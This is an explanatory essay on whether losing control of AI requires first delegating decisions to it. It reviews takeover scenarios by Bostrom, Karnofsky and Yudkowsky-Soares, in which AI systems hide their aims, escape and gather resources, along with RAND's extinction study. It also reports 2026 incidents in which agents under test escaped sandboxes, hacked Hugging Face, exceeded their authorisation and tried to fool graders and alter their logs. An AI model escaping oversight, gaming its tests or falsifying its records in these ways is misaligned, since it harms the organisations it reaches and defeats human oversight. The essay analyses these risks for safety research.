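# Whether losing control of AI requires first handing decisions over to it

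## What counts as handing a decision to AI

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as an outcome in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. This outcome remains hypothetical, and experts differ widely on how likely it is. They also disagree about how it would happen. Some hold that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm only if governments and companies had first put them in charge of something important, such as power grids, money, weapons or policy. Others hold that a capable enough system could take such control from a modest starting point by breaking into computers or manipulating people. Still others regard the handover itself as the catastrophe, even if no AI system seizes power.

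The extreme case of losing control is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity's future against human wishes. But the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". A self-copying program that nobody could remove from the internet would be out of control, but it might be no worse than a persistent computer worm.

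If catastrophe requires prior delegation, a society that never delegates the relevant decisions is safe from it, however capable its AI systems become, and nobody has to solve the much harder problem of making those systems trustworthy. Every institution with important decisions to hand over must hold back, though, and one defector may undo this protection. If delegation only makes catastrophe easier, withholding decisions lowers the risk without eliminating it. A company that kept every decision for its staff could still lose control of a system running in its own data centre.

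Whether losing control of AI requires first delegating decisions to it depends on what counts as delegation. If building an AI system and switching it on count, the claim is trivially true, because people must do both before any AI catastrophe. The claim is interesting only if delegation means something narrower, namely an institution's choice to let an AI system make decisions, either formally or because its people approve whatever the system proposes.

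### Given or gained

The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, names two factors that could contribute to loss of control. The first is that people increasingly hand important decisions to AI and find them harder to take back. They hand them over because AI systems are cheaper or more effective than human judgement, and because users tend to overrate the systems' reliability. As production comes to depend on AI, the cost of reintroducing human control rises, and society may drift toward an outcome that it would not have chosen and that no developer intended. The second factor is that AI systems actively increase their own influence and reduce human control. To do this, they need both the disposition to try and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from misalignment, where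 a system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended.

The two factors are compatible. The paper argues that it will probably be easier for AI systems to gain more control if people have already handed over a significant amount. This is a claim that delegation helps, which is much weaker than claiming it is required.

A sentence near the end of the same discussion treats control over important systems as necessary for a model to pose an existential risk, but leaves open how the model gets that control. The sentence also appears in Annex A, Technology & Science Insights and Foresight's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which the Government Office for Science published alongside. According to the annex, people must hand the model a degree of control over high-impact systems, for example weapons or finance, or else the model must "gain" that control itself. It would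 then also need to be able to manipulate those systems while defeating attempts to stop it. This can be misread as meaning that somebody must first put AI in charge of the weapons. The annex's executive summary mentions only gaining control over critical systems. The annex's pathways to catastrophe include one in which people grant AI more control until they depend irreversibly on systems they do not fully understand, and another in which a misaligned system pursues its goals harmfully and avoids correction or shutdown. The House of Lords Library repeated the "given or gained" wording in a briefing for a debate in January 2026.

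The widely used terms "passive" and "active" loss of control come from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which thirty countries commissioned. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, passive loss of control occurs when people stop exercising appropriate oversight. This can happen because decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, because people trust automated decisions too much (automation bias), or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. Active loss of control occurs when AI systems undermine human control, either because someone designed them to or because they are misaligned. Passive loss of control involves delegation by definition, so the dispute about whether delegation is necessary concerns the active kind.

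The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) devotes its loss-of-control section to that kind and covers the passive kind in a footnote. It lists three factors that would need to be present: AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities in that way, and humans must deploy the systems where they "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm".

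The words "or can gain" make the deployment factor depend partly on the capability factor. Without them, anyone could rule out the scenario by checking that the deployer had granted the system nothing dangerous. But a system good enough at finding software flaws, or at persuading an employee to share a password, can start with narrow access and end with wide access. So the more capable the system, the less its owner learns from a list of what he gave it. Starting access still changes the odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts a system with access to cloud computing, which has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out its own model weights, with a customer service chatbot that lacks them. On this formula, though, starting access cannot settle the matter alone, and how little would suffice depends on how much capability one assumes.

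Bengio and colleagues, writing in July 2026, keep both kinds of loss in their definition and add that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, a case that fits neither kind very well. They cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can reach a high degree of goal-directed autonomy and even earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Someone who releases such an agent does not have to hand it any decision that an institution used to make. Bengio and colleagues also allow for gradual change, in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single event that could be called a loss.

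### Four arrangements at a power company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "access" to mean the resources and channels through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a link to other software, and "permissions" to mean the system's authorisations to take specific actions. A system can therefore have access that nobody intended, whereas someone has to grant it permission. Authority over a decision is separate from both and cannot be inferred from either.

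Take an imaginary power company. Its dispatcher, the person on shift in the control room, decides which generators run and which lines to disconnect when demand outruns supply. The company could bring in AI in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | Who settles grid decisions | What the AI has permission to do | Can the AI reach the switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser; the dispatcher checks each proposal | The dispatcher | Recommend | Not directly |
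| Adviser; the dispatcher approves every proposal | The AI, in practice | Recommend | Not directly |
| Automatic controller | The AI | Operate the switches | Yes |
| Coding agent in the billing department | The dispatcher | Edit billing software | Yes, with network credentials on its machine |

The two advisers have identical permissions and access. They differ only in the dispatcher's habits, so inspecting the software would not tell them apart. Such habits form easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. Annotation is low-stakes, and a dispatcher who could cause a blackout may be more careful. Still, older research found that people also followed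 incorrect automated advice in aviation and task monitoring. A dispatcher who has come to rely on AI in this way may also find it hard to resume making the decisions. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of AI support.

Letting the controller act automatically is delegation in the plainest sense, and the company can end it by revoking a permission. Changing a setting won't stop the dispatcher from rubber-stamping, so the company would have to get him to check again.

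The coding agent is harder to classify. Nobody chose to let it make decisions about electricity. Perhaps an engineer left the grid credentials in a configuration file to save time. If the agent used them to disconnect a city, the company would have lost control of part of its grid without having delegated any decision about it. A firm rule against letting AI run the grid would not have prevented this, but deleting the credentials would have. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Bengio and colleagues put it first among their ten principles for managing AI agents.

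The company could be said to have handed over control through carelessness, and that is a defensible use of the words. But if every credential left unsecured counts as handing over control, then "no catastrophe without handing over" is close to true by definition. The advice that follows from it also changes, from keeping decisions with people to leaving no security hole in any network, which few organisations have managed.

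### Decision handoff and trust handoff

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed two related terms, which *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* takes up. Decision handoff means letting AI systems make decisions autonomously, in name or in practice. This includes both the adviser whose recommendations are always approved and the automatic controller. Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose, and relying on them not to.

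His small examples come from programming. A programmer hands off trust when he lets Anthropic's Claude write most of his code, knowing that it could insert security holes he would miss. A programmer who states a broad goal and then presses a key to accept whatever comes back has handed off decisions. The large examples come from the group's own story, *AI 2027*. In it, people hand off trust to a system that runs as many thousands of copies, helps to secure the network it runs on and is designing its successor. They hand off decisions when a committee that is nominally in charge approves a treaty its AI systems negotiated, because it has learnt that objections waste time.

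Handing over trust and handing over decisions can each occur without the other. Kokotajlo compares the choice to hand over decisions to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate might be honest and obedient but still have values, or an appetite for risk, that would make it a mistake to let him run the organisation. His group also expects, without much confidence, that those in charge of AI programmes will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. Superhuman systems could then have practical control of their own data centres while people still make most of the important decisions in the outside world. A takeover would be possible during that period, even though people had put AI in charge of very little.

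In a reply in *Words of What Could Be*, Onni called both terms "slippery" and objected to treating a spectrum as a binary and then as an event with a date. Onni argued that a company's employees could destroy it if they all resolved to, but nobody would naturally say the shareholders had handed trust to the workforce, because the incentives against destroying the company are so strong. Onni thought it better to ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether one AI holds power or many competing AIs do. The group answered that the concepts are falsifiable, but agreed that they should be easier to measure and admitted being somewhat dissatisfied with its own proposal.

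The objection does the most damage to the main claim one would want to make about trust handoff, which is "no takeover without trust handoff." On a loose reading, trust handoff only means that an AI system was in a position to take over. The claim can then hardly be false, because any system that took over was evidently in that position. On a strict reading, someone must have put the system there and relied on it. The claim can then be false, because a system could secretly break into that position without anyone trusting it. "No takeover without decision handoff" is a substantive claim on either reading, and it is the one worth testing.

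The boundary of decision handoff is also unclear. Another commenter imagined a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings and analyses written by an AI system, and suspected that he had in effect handed his decisions over. The same suspicion applies to the careful dispatcher if he checks each of the AI's proposals against a picture of the grid that the same system produced.

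Handing decisions to AI does not meet the definition of loss of control while people can still reverse the handoff. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* holds that AI systems might later hand decisions back, and that societies should therefore not dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. Passive loss of control begins when people can no longer reverse the handoff. The UK government describes this when it warns of the rising cost of reintroducing human control.

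### Striking out a delegation

Handing a particular decision to AI could be a necessary, sufficient or contributing condition for losing control of the AI. With everything else held fixed, the delegation is necessary if control cannot be lost without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that control is lost. It is contributing if it makes loss of control more likely, but control could still be lost without it or kept with it. Delegation is not sufficient in general, since companies let software make decisions every day and keep control of it. The disagreement is over whether delegation is necessary or only contributing.

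The counterfactual test can tell these apart in a given case by removing one delegation that preceded the outcome, leaving the system's abilities, goals and other access unchanged, and checking whether the outcome still follows. Suppose the power company's automatic controller is misaligned and blacks out a region. Now suppose it had no permission to operate the switches. If it ran on an isolated machine with no other way to reach them or influence the staff, the blackout would not happen, so the delegation was necessary in that case. If the machine shared a network with the switches and the system could find a way to reach them over it, the blackout would be later or less likely, so the delegation only contributed. In the billing agent's case, there is no delegation of grid decisions to remove, so the blackout still happens.

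The test can mislead in at least two ways. First, if either of two delegations would have been enough to cause the outcome, removing only one doesn't change the outcome, and one might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Both have to be removed together. Competition between firms readily produces this pattern, because a rival may hand over a decision that the first firm kept. Second, delegation can increase capability. If people let a system help design its successor or earn money for more computers, some of the later abilities come from that earlier delegation. Removing only the last handover before the catastrophe, while keeping the abilities that came from earlier ones, would make delegation look less important than it was.

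A scenario in which reckless delegation ends in disaster shows that delegation is one route to disaster, but even a hundred more would not show that it is the only one. A single credible scenario that ends in disaster without such delegation would refute the claim that it is necessary. Whether that scenario is credible depends largely on the abilities its author assumes and on how little access the system has at the start.

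## Takeover by a system that was given no authority

Three well-known scenarios describe a takeover by an AI system that no government, army or utility has put in charge of anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the first in 2014. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the second in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the third in 2025. Each scenario begins inside the organisation that built the system, and needs an account of how software on somebody else's computers gets money, machines of its own and people to work for it.

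### One system that outgrows its makers

The takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, programmers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve its own design but relies on them for direction. As the system improves, it does more of the design work itself, and the recursive self-improvement phase begins once it does most of that work. Each version is then better than the last at designing the next, and by the end of the phase the system is far more intelligent than any person.

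Bostrom credits the system with "superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy, persuasion and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. The system is therefore a better hacker than every security team on Earth working together. The rest of the story may seem too easy because of this assumption.

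In the covert preparation phase, the system makes a long-term plan and behaves well so that its programmers see no reason to shut it down. If they have kept it off the internet, it persuades one of them to connect it or finds a flaw in the barrier. Once online, it earns or steals money and buys computing power. It can pay or persuade people to do physical tasks for it, or take over remotely controlled laboratory equipment. It needs to act extensively in the physical world only in the last phase, overt implementation, when it is strong enough to stop pretending. Until then it needs electricity and working computers, which people supply for their own purposes.

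In Bostrom's story, the programmers let the system take over the work of improving itself. If they had kept that work and used the system only as a tool, the second phase would not have happened, or it would have gone at the pace of human research. The takeover may therefore depend on this private delegation, even though no public institution delegates anything to the system.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

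In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues without assuming superintelligence. He supposes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and nothing more. It is dangerous because its owner can run so many copies of it.

The number follows from the fact that training a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computation human-level AI would need, and he assumes that such AI arrives around 2036. He puts training at 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy at 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years. The computation used for training could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age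 population and well over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The result depends on these estimates, and if running a copy takes ten times as much computation, there are only 30 million copies. But even then, one company would have a workforce the size of a large country's, made up of skilled workers who never sleep.

These copies earn money by trading, writing software and inventing things, and use it to rent more servers. They also research how to run more copies on the same hardware. They deceive or blackmail some people into helping them. Other people help because the AIs tell them, honestly, that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better.

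The weak point of such a takeover is that people could cut the power to the servers once they realised what was happening. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would need a "headquarters", a place where they could run servers and later factories without being shut down. Human allies might rent or buy it in their own names, so that the authorities would see only a business. Or the AIs might exploit security holes in the company's own data centre, so that they appeared to be working for the company while using its machines for themselves. The physical world becomes essential at this stage, because a headquarters could survive discovery only if it had robots, weapons or enough human allies to make governments hesitate before attacking it.

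Karnofsky describes two versions of an AI takeover. In the first, which he thinks more likely, people delegate a great deal to AI. Companies use it throughout the economy, and it takes part in senior business decisions and perhaps operates vehicles and military drones. But he says this wide rollout "isn't strictly necessary". In the second version, people have been cautious and run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers. One system breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits a handful of people and starts earning money.

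Whether the second version works depends on growth. Suppose ten copies get out and each earns twice what its servers cost every month. Each copy can then pay for itself and one more, so the population doubles monthly and passes a billion in 27 months. The early doublings would be hard to spot because the operation would look like a small trading firm with a large computing bill. But once it used a noticeable share of the world's data centres, it would push up prices and attract journalists, and the data centres' owners would want to know who was paying. The escaped system would have to reach safety before it became that noticeable. Karnofsky gives reasons to think it could, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

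Contrary to the advice to hold back, he also thinks the situation is "in many ways even more dangerous" if people do not create many AIs, because one that escapes faces little competition for server space. He is right about the competition, but a cautious society would also have fewer human-level systems that might escape, and its security staff would have fewer places to search. The argument shows that idle computing power is a hazard, but not that caution makes things worse.

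Both versions assume that people have, for whatever reason, built AI systems that set out to overthrow them. Karnofsky states this premise openly and leaves discussion of it to other essays. In the first version, a great many systems must share this aim and coordinate without any of them informing on the rest. The second needs only one such system at the outset, though its copies must go on sharing its aim. For the question of delegation, the second version is stronger because it assumes less about how AIs in general behave and because nobody outside the developer hands over any authority.

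### The model that got out

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They expect nearly any goal it acquired to give it a reason to remove people, because people could interfere with its plans and they use resources that it could use. The middle of the book illustrates how this might happen with a story, and they are confident only of its ending, in which everyone dies.

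In the story, a company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, running on an enormous number of chips to work on famous unsolved math problems. Sable reasons in a form the staff cannot read. While working, it forms its own plans, and copies of it later end up on computers that Galvanic does not oversee. Sable gets money through theft and online work and spends it on more computers. It also gains human helpers, only some of whom know they work for an AI.

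Sable still needs people to run power stations and make chips, so it does not try to kill everyone at the first opportunity. It arranges the release of an engineered disease that leaves many survivors with cancer. In response, governments and companies give AI systems more computing power to search for treatments, and they bring in robots to do the jobs of the sick and the dead. By the time the machines can maintain themselves, people have built most of what Sable needed.

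People do delegate decisions to AI in this story, but only after Sable has escaped, and Sable causes them to do it. If governments had refused to turn to AI in the epidemic, Sable would have lost its quickest route to a self-sustaining industry, but it would still have been at large with money, computers, helpers and a laboratory willing to work for it. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, humans had already lost control, because nobody had a clear way to regain it. The later delegation helped Sable turn that loss of control into a takeover.

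Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also take this possibility seriously, but describe it much more soberly. They advise anyone deploying AI to plan for the possibility that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. A manager who gives an AI system control of a budget because it has misled him has still delegated a decision, so there is a delegation to remove when applying the counterfactual test. A rule against delegating would help only if people followed it even when they sincerely believed they had good reason to make an exception.

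### What the developer still decides

Even without any public delegation, the developer in these scenarios still chooses to train the system, run it and connect it to something. Training and running it are trivially necessary, but the scale at which it runs matters a great deal in Karnofsky's first version, where hundreds of millions of copies do the company's research and earn its money.

Bostrom's scenario casts doubt on whether a careful developer could keep control of a system by leaving it unconnected. His programmers may have kept the system off every network, but it escapes through the people who talk to it. If a developer also let nobody read its output, there would be no point in running it. Any useful system therefore has at least one channel to the world, even if that channel is a single engineer. How much the system could do through that channel depends on how persuasive it is,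 and Bostrom assumes it is more persuasive than everyone else combined.

In all three scenarios, AI systems take control through their own capability, without anyone delegating decisions to them. Stix and colleagues include this possibility in their idea of a "state of vulnerability", which a society reaches once its AI systems either have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control or "could independently acquire" them.

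Critics reply that a scenario can reach any outcome if it assumes enough capability. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that writing of this kind, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, aims to show that catastrophe is conceivable but leaves the mechanism vague. They still take the danger seriously, and argue that autonomous cyber-weapons could cause a catastrophic loss of control well before superintelligence exists. But in their scenario a state builds the weapon to attack infrastructure, so it has already delegated a great deal to the system.

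Yudkowsky and Soares usually answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that someone playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a fair reply, and the lack of a detailed plan does not refute them. But chess starts with equal forces. If the program had to start without its queen and both rooks, a grandmaster would win, however much better the program was at choosing moves. An AI system on a rented server starts far behind the people who own the server, the power station and the police force. The chess analogy holds only if superior intelligence can overcome that handicap, and nobody knows how large a handicap it can overcome.

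Evidence from present systems doesn't settle the question either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found today's systems unable to bring about a loss of control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That report appeared in February, some months before AI agents broke into systems that nobody had given them access to. Those incidents bear on the ability to gain access and perhaps the ability to evade oversight, but not on the long-range planning that Bostrom's covert phase requires.

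### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The most detailed test of such claims is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Only complete extinction counted as success, so a collapse of civilisation that left a few thousand survivors counted as a failure for the AI.

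The researchers examined three routes and found nuclear war the least promising. They concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed off the dinosaurs.

Disease came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the team reckoned that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Reducing eight billion people to 4,000 would require a death rate of 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come near to total lethality, but the AI would have to find the communities that cut themselves off when they heard the news and kill them by some other means.

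The third route, deliberate overheating of the planet, troubled the team most. Industry can make gases that have a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces annually, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could escape warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it. Someone would have to run enormous chemical production for years without the monitoring agencies noticing.

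The team inferred from the three routes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It must have extinction as its objective. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It must be able to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing. And it must be able to keep running without people to maintain it, because it would have to hunt down the last survivors after society had stopped working. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but is possible.

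RAND's second requirement is that the AI have control, but the AI may take that control without people handing it over. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, lists three alternative ways in which AI might lead to nuclear use: a government might deliberately bring AI into the chain of decision, an AI might deceive the people who decide, or it might gain unauthorised control. The Sociable's article treats these as a list of steps and says that humans would need to give the AI decision-making powers. Under the counterfactual test, a ban on AI in nuclear command removes only the first. For pathogens and greenhouse gases, the report requires the AI to have human help or capable robots, but does not say that anyone must have assigned them to it.

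The requirement of intent also weakens the case made by people who fear delegation most. According to the report, extinction by any of the three routes would be plausible only if an actor deliberately sought it. If that is right, governments could hand a great deal to AI systems, and suffer for it, without accidentally causing human extinction. They might still lose control in the passive sense, which the study was not meant to examine.

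### Conquest without extermination

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI would not need to be able to kill everyone before taking control. Conquerors rarely kill the population they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that had won control of humanity in this way could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed, if that was its goal.

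The reply is right that takeover does not require extinction, so even a proof that AI could not exterminate humanity would leave takeover possible. However, the Dutch example supports less than it appears to. The figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender. More importantly, the bombers belonged to a state with an army already inside the country that could occupy its towns and enforce orders for the next five years. A system in a data centre might frighten a government into surrendering, but it would then need people or machines to make the surrender last.

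The reply also objects that RAND considered only three routes, although a superintelligence might think of others. One reader commented below the post that the obvious next step was to name one. The Observatory thinks it is hopeless to try to foresee a superintelligence's methods, while the reader sees no way to assess a threat whose methods nobody will specify. They disagree about who has the burden of proof. Although RAND's study cannot rule out a fourth route, the possibility of one does not show how likely it is.

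### Whether it could do without us

RAND's fourth requirement, survival without human maintainers, distinguishes a takeover from an extinction more than the others do. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and their chips come from some of the most complicated factories ever built. An AI that released a deadly pathogen would kill the engineers who maintain it. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

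Dubber and Lazar argue that even if an army lost control of an armed robot, the robot would run out of fuel and ammunition, and they compare such an event to an industrial accident. They argue that software does not have this limit, because it can copy itself and strike again without supplies. That is true of a program spreading across computers that other people keep running. The power company still sends out repair crews after a storm, and the cloud provider still replaces failed disks, without knowing that some of this work benefits an escaped AI. The AI depends on this work, but that dependence does not constrain it until it does something that stops people from going to work.

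For this reason, most people who take these scenarios seriously describe an AI that waits. Karnofsky's AIs behave well, apart from scattered incidents, until they have a real chance of winning. Sable keeps its human workers until robots can replace them. One comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* observes that after a loss of control the AI would have no need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. In the meantime it could use human labour. The post itself suggests that an AI might rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, and it criticises RAND for assuming that spreading a pathogen would require capable robots, when money or persuasion might be enough.

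Hiring people meets only part of RAND's requirement. An AI can rely on paid workers while society still works and wages still buy something, but not at the end of an extinction, when the last maintenance crew would have to keep the generators running for an employer that was killing everyone else. For that stage, the AI needs machines that can repair and replace both themselves and the equipment that makes their parts.

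An AI that has already taken control may be able to wait indefinitely, but one that is still hiding cannot count on that. Its developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer model, an investigator may find its servers, or another AI with different aims may get ahead of it. These risks add up the longer it prepares, so an AI that expected to be stopped or overtaken might act before it was ready. It would then fail in the way RAND describes, though possibly after killing a great many people.

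How long an AI with no authority would have to wait before it could take over depends largely on what people build in the meantime. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots in ordinary use might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Their owners would have bought them to stack shelves or weld car doors, without handing over any decision they thought important. If nobody had bought such robots, the AI would have to get its own made by contractors who did not know their customer, and each factory would increase the chance that somebody noticed. Ordinary automation would shorten the wait even if every government had handed no decisions to AI.

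## AI agents that reached systems nobody had given them

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies broke into computers that nobody had given them permission to use. Each of the takeover stories includes a step like this, in which a system with little access gains more. The incidents offer some evidence on how much access people have to grant an AI before it can gain the rest itself.

In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, in July. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its own, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that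 evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Eleven days in July

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But they could install software packages from an internal service, which was connected to the internet so it could download them.

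OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several warning signs about this arrangement, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, during training, an agent left a note on the package service to ask whether others had found a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board, and by the end of June they had reached the internet through it and gained administrator rights over it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July, those leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating through it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed.

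On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. That evening a stuck agent found a way to restart a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

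About 700 agents joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. A safety test that ran one agent at a time could easily have missed this, because the agents urged one another on.

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. They also took credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the runs.

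### What the agents were after

The agents had worked out their flags within hours, using a shortcut that bypassed the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how this grader worked so the agents could fool it. OpenAI and the investigators at Hugging Face give more weight to the agents' search for answers to steal. On either account the agents were trying to pass a test, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they feared, so an agent could have passed by handing in its flag on the first day.

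The agents showed no wish to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second hesitated, because its instructions covered a practice target and not a real company, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this as authorisation, though no human had given any. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued without them.

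Karnofsky's larger scenario requires many copies to cooperate without exposing one another, and the July agents cooperated more than one might have expected. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues also estimate that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% partly succeeded, though only in small trials. As far as the investigators could see, the agents meant to deceive the automatic grader and gave little thought to human supervisors. This is very different from the patient deception in Bostrom's story, but a security team may rely on the same records as a grader, so a falsified record could mislead both.

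The percentages are rough because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not query the unreleased model most responsible, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The intrusion itself is not in doubt, since Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved.

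### Other cases

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three Anthropic models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

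Company disclosures don't show how often agents behave like this, because they leave out the runs in which nothing happened. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) cites a study that includes those runs, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That rate covers trivial actions as well as serious ones, and it would probably be different in ordinary use.

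In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, though many of these may be harmless. On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by then, IBTimes UK reports, and the more than 80 alleged incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. No court has tested the state's claims. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

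California's complaint against OpenAI includes a June incident in which the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In another incident, on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

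### What people granted and what the agents took

| Case | What people had granted or left open | What the agents took |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Orders to attack practice software; a package service with an internet connection; reduced safeguards; days of running with no monitor on their reasoning; credentials exposed online | Internet access; a way to talk to one another; control of dozens of servers; five customer datasets |
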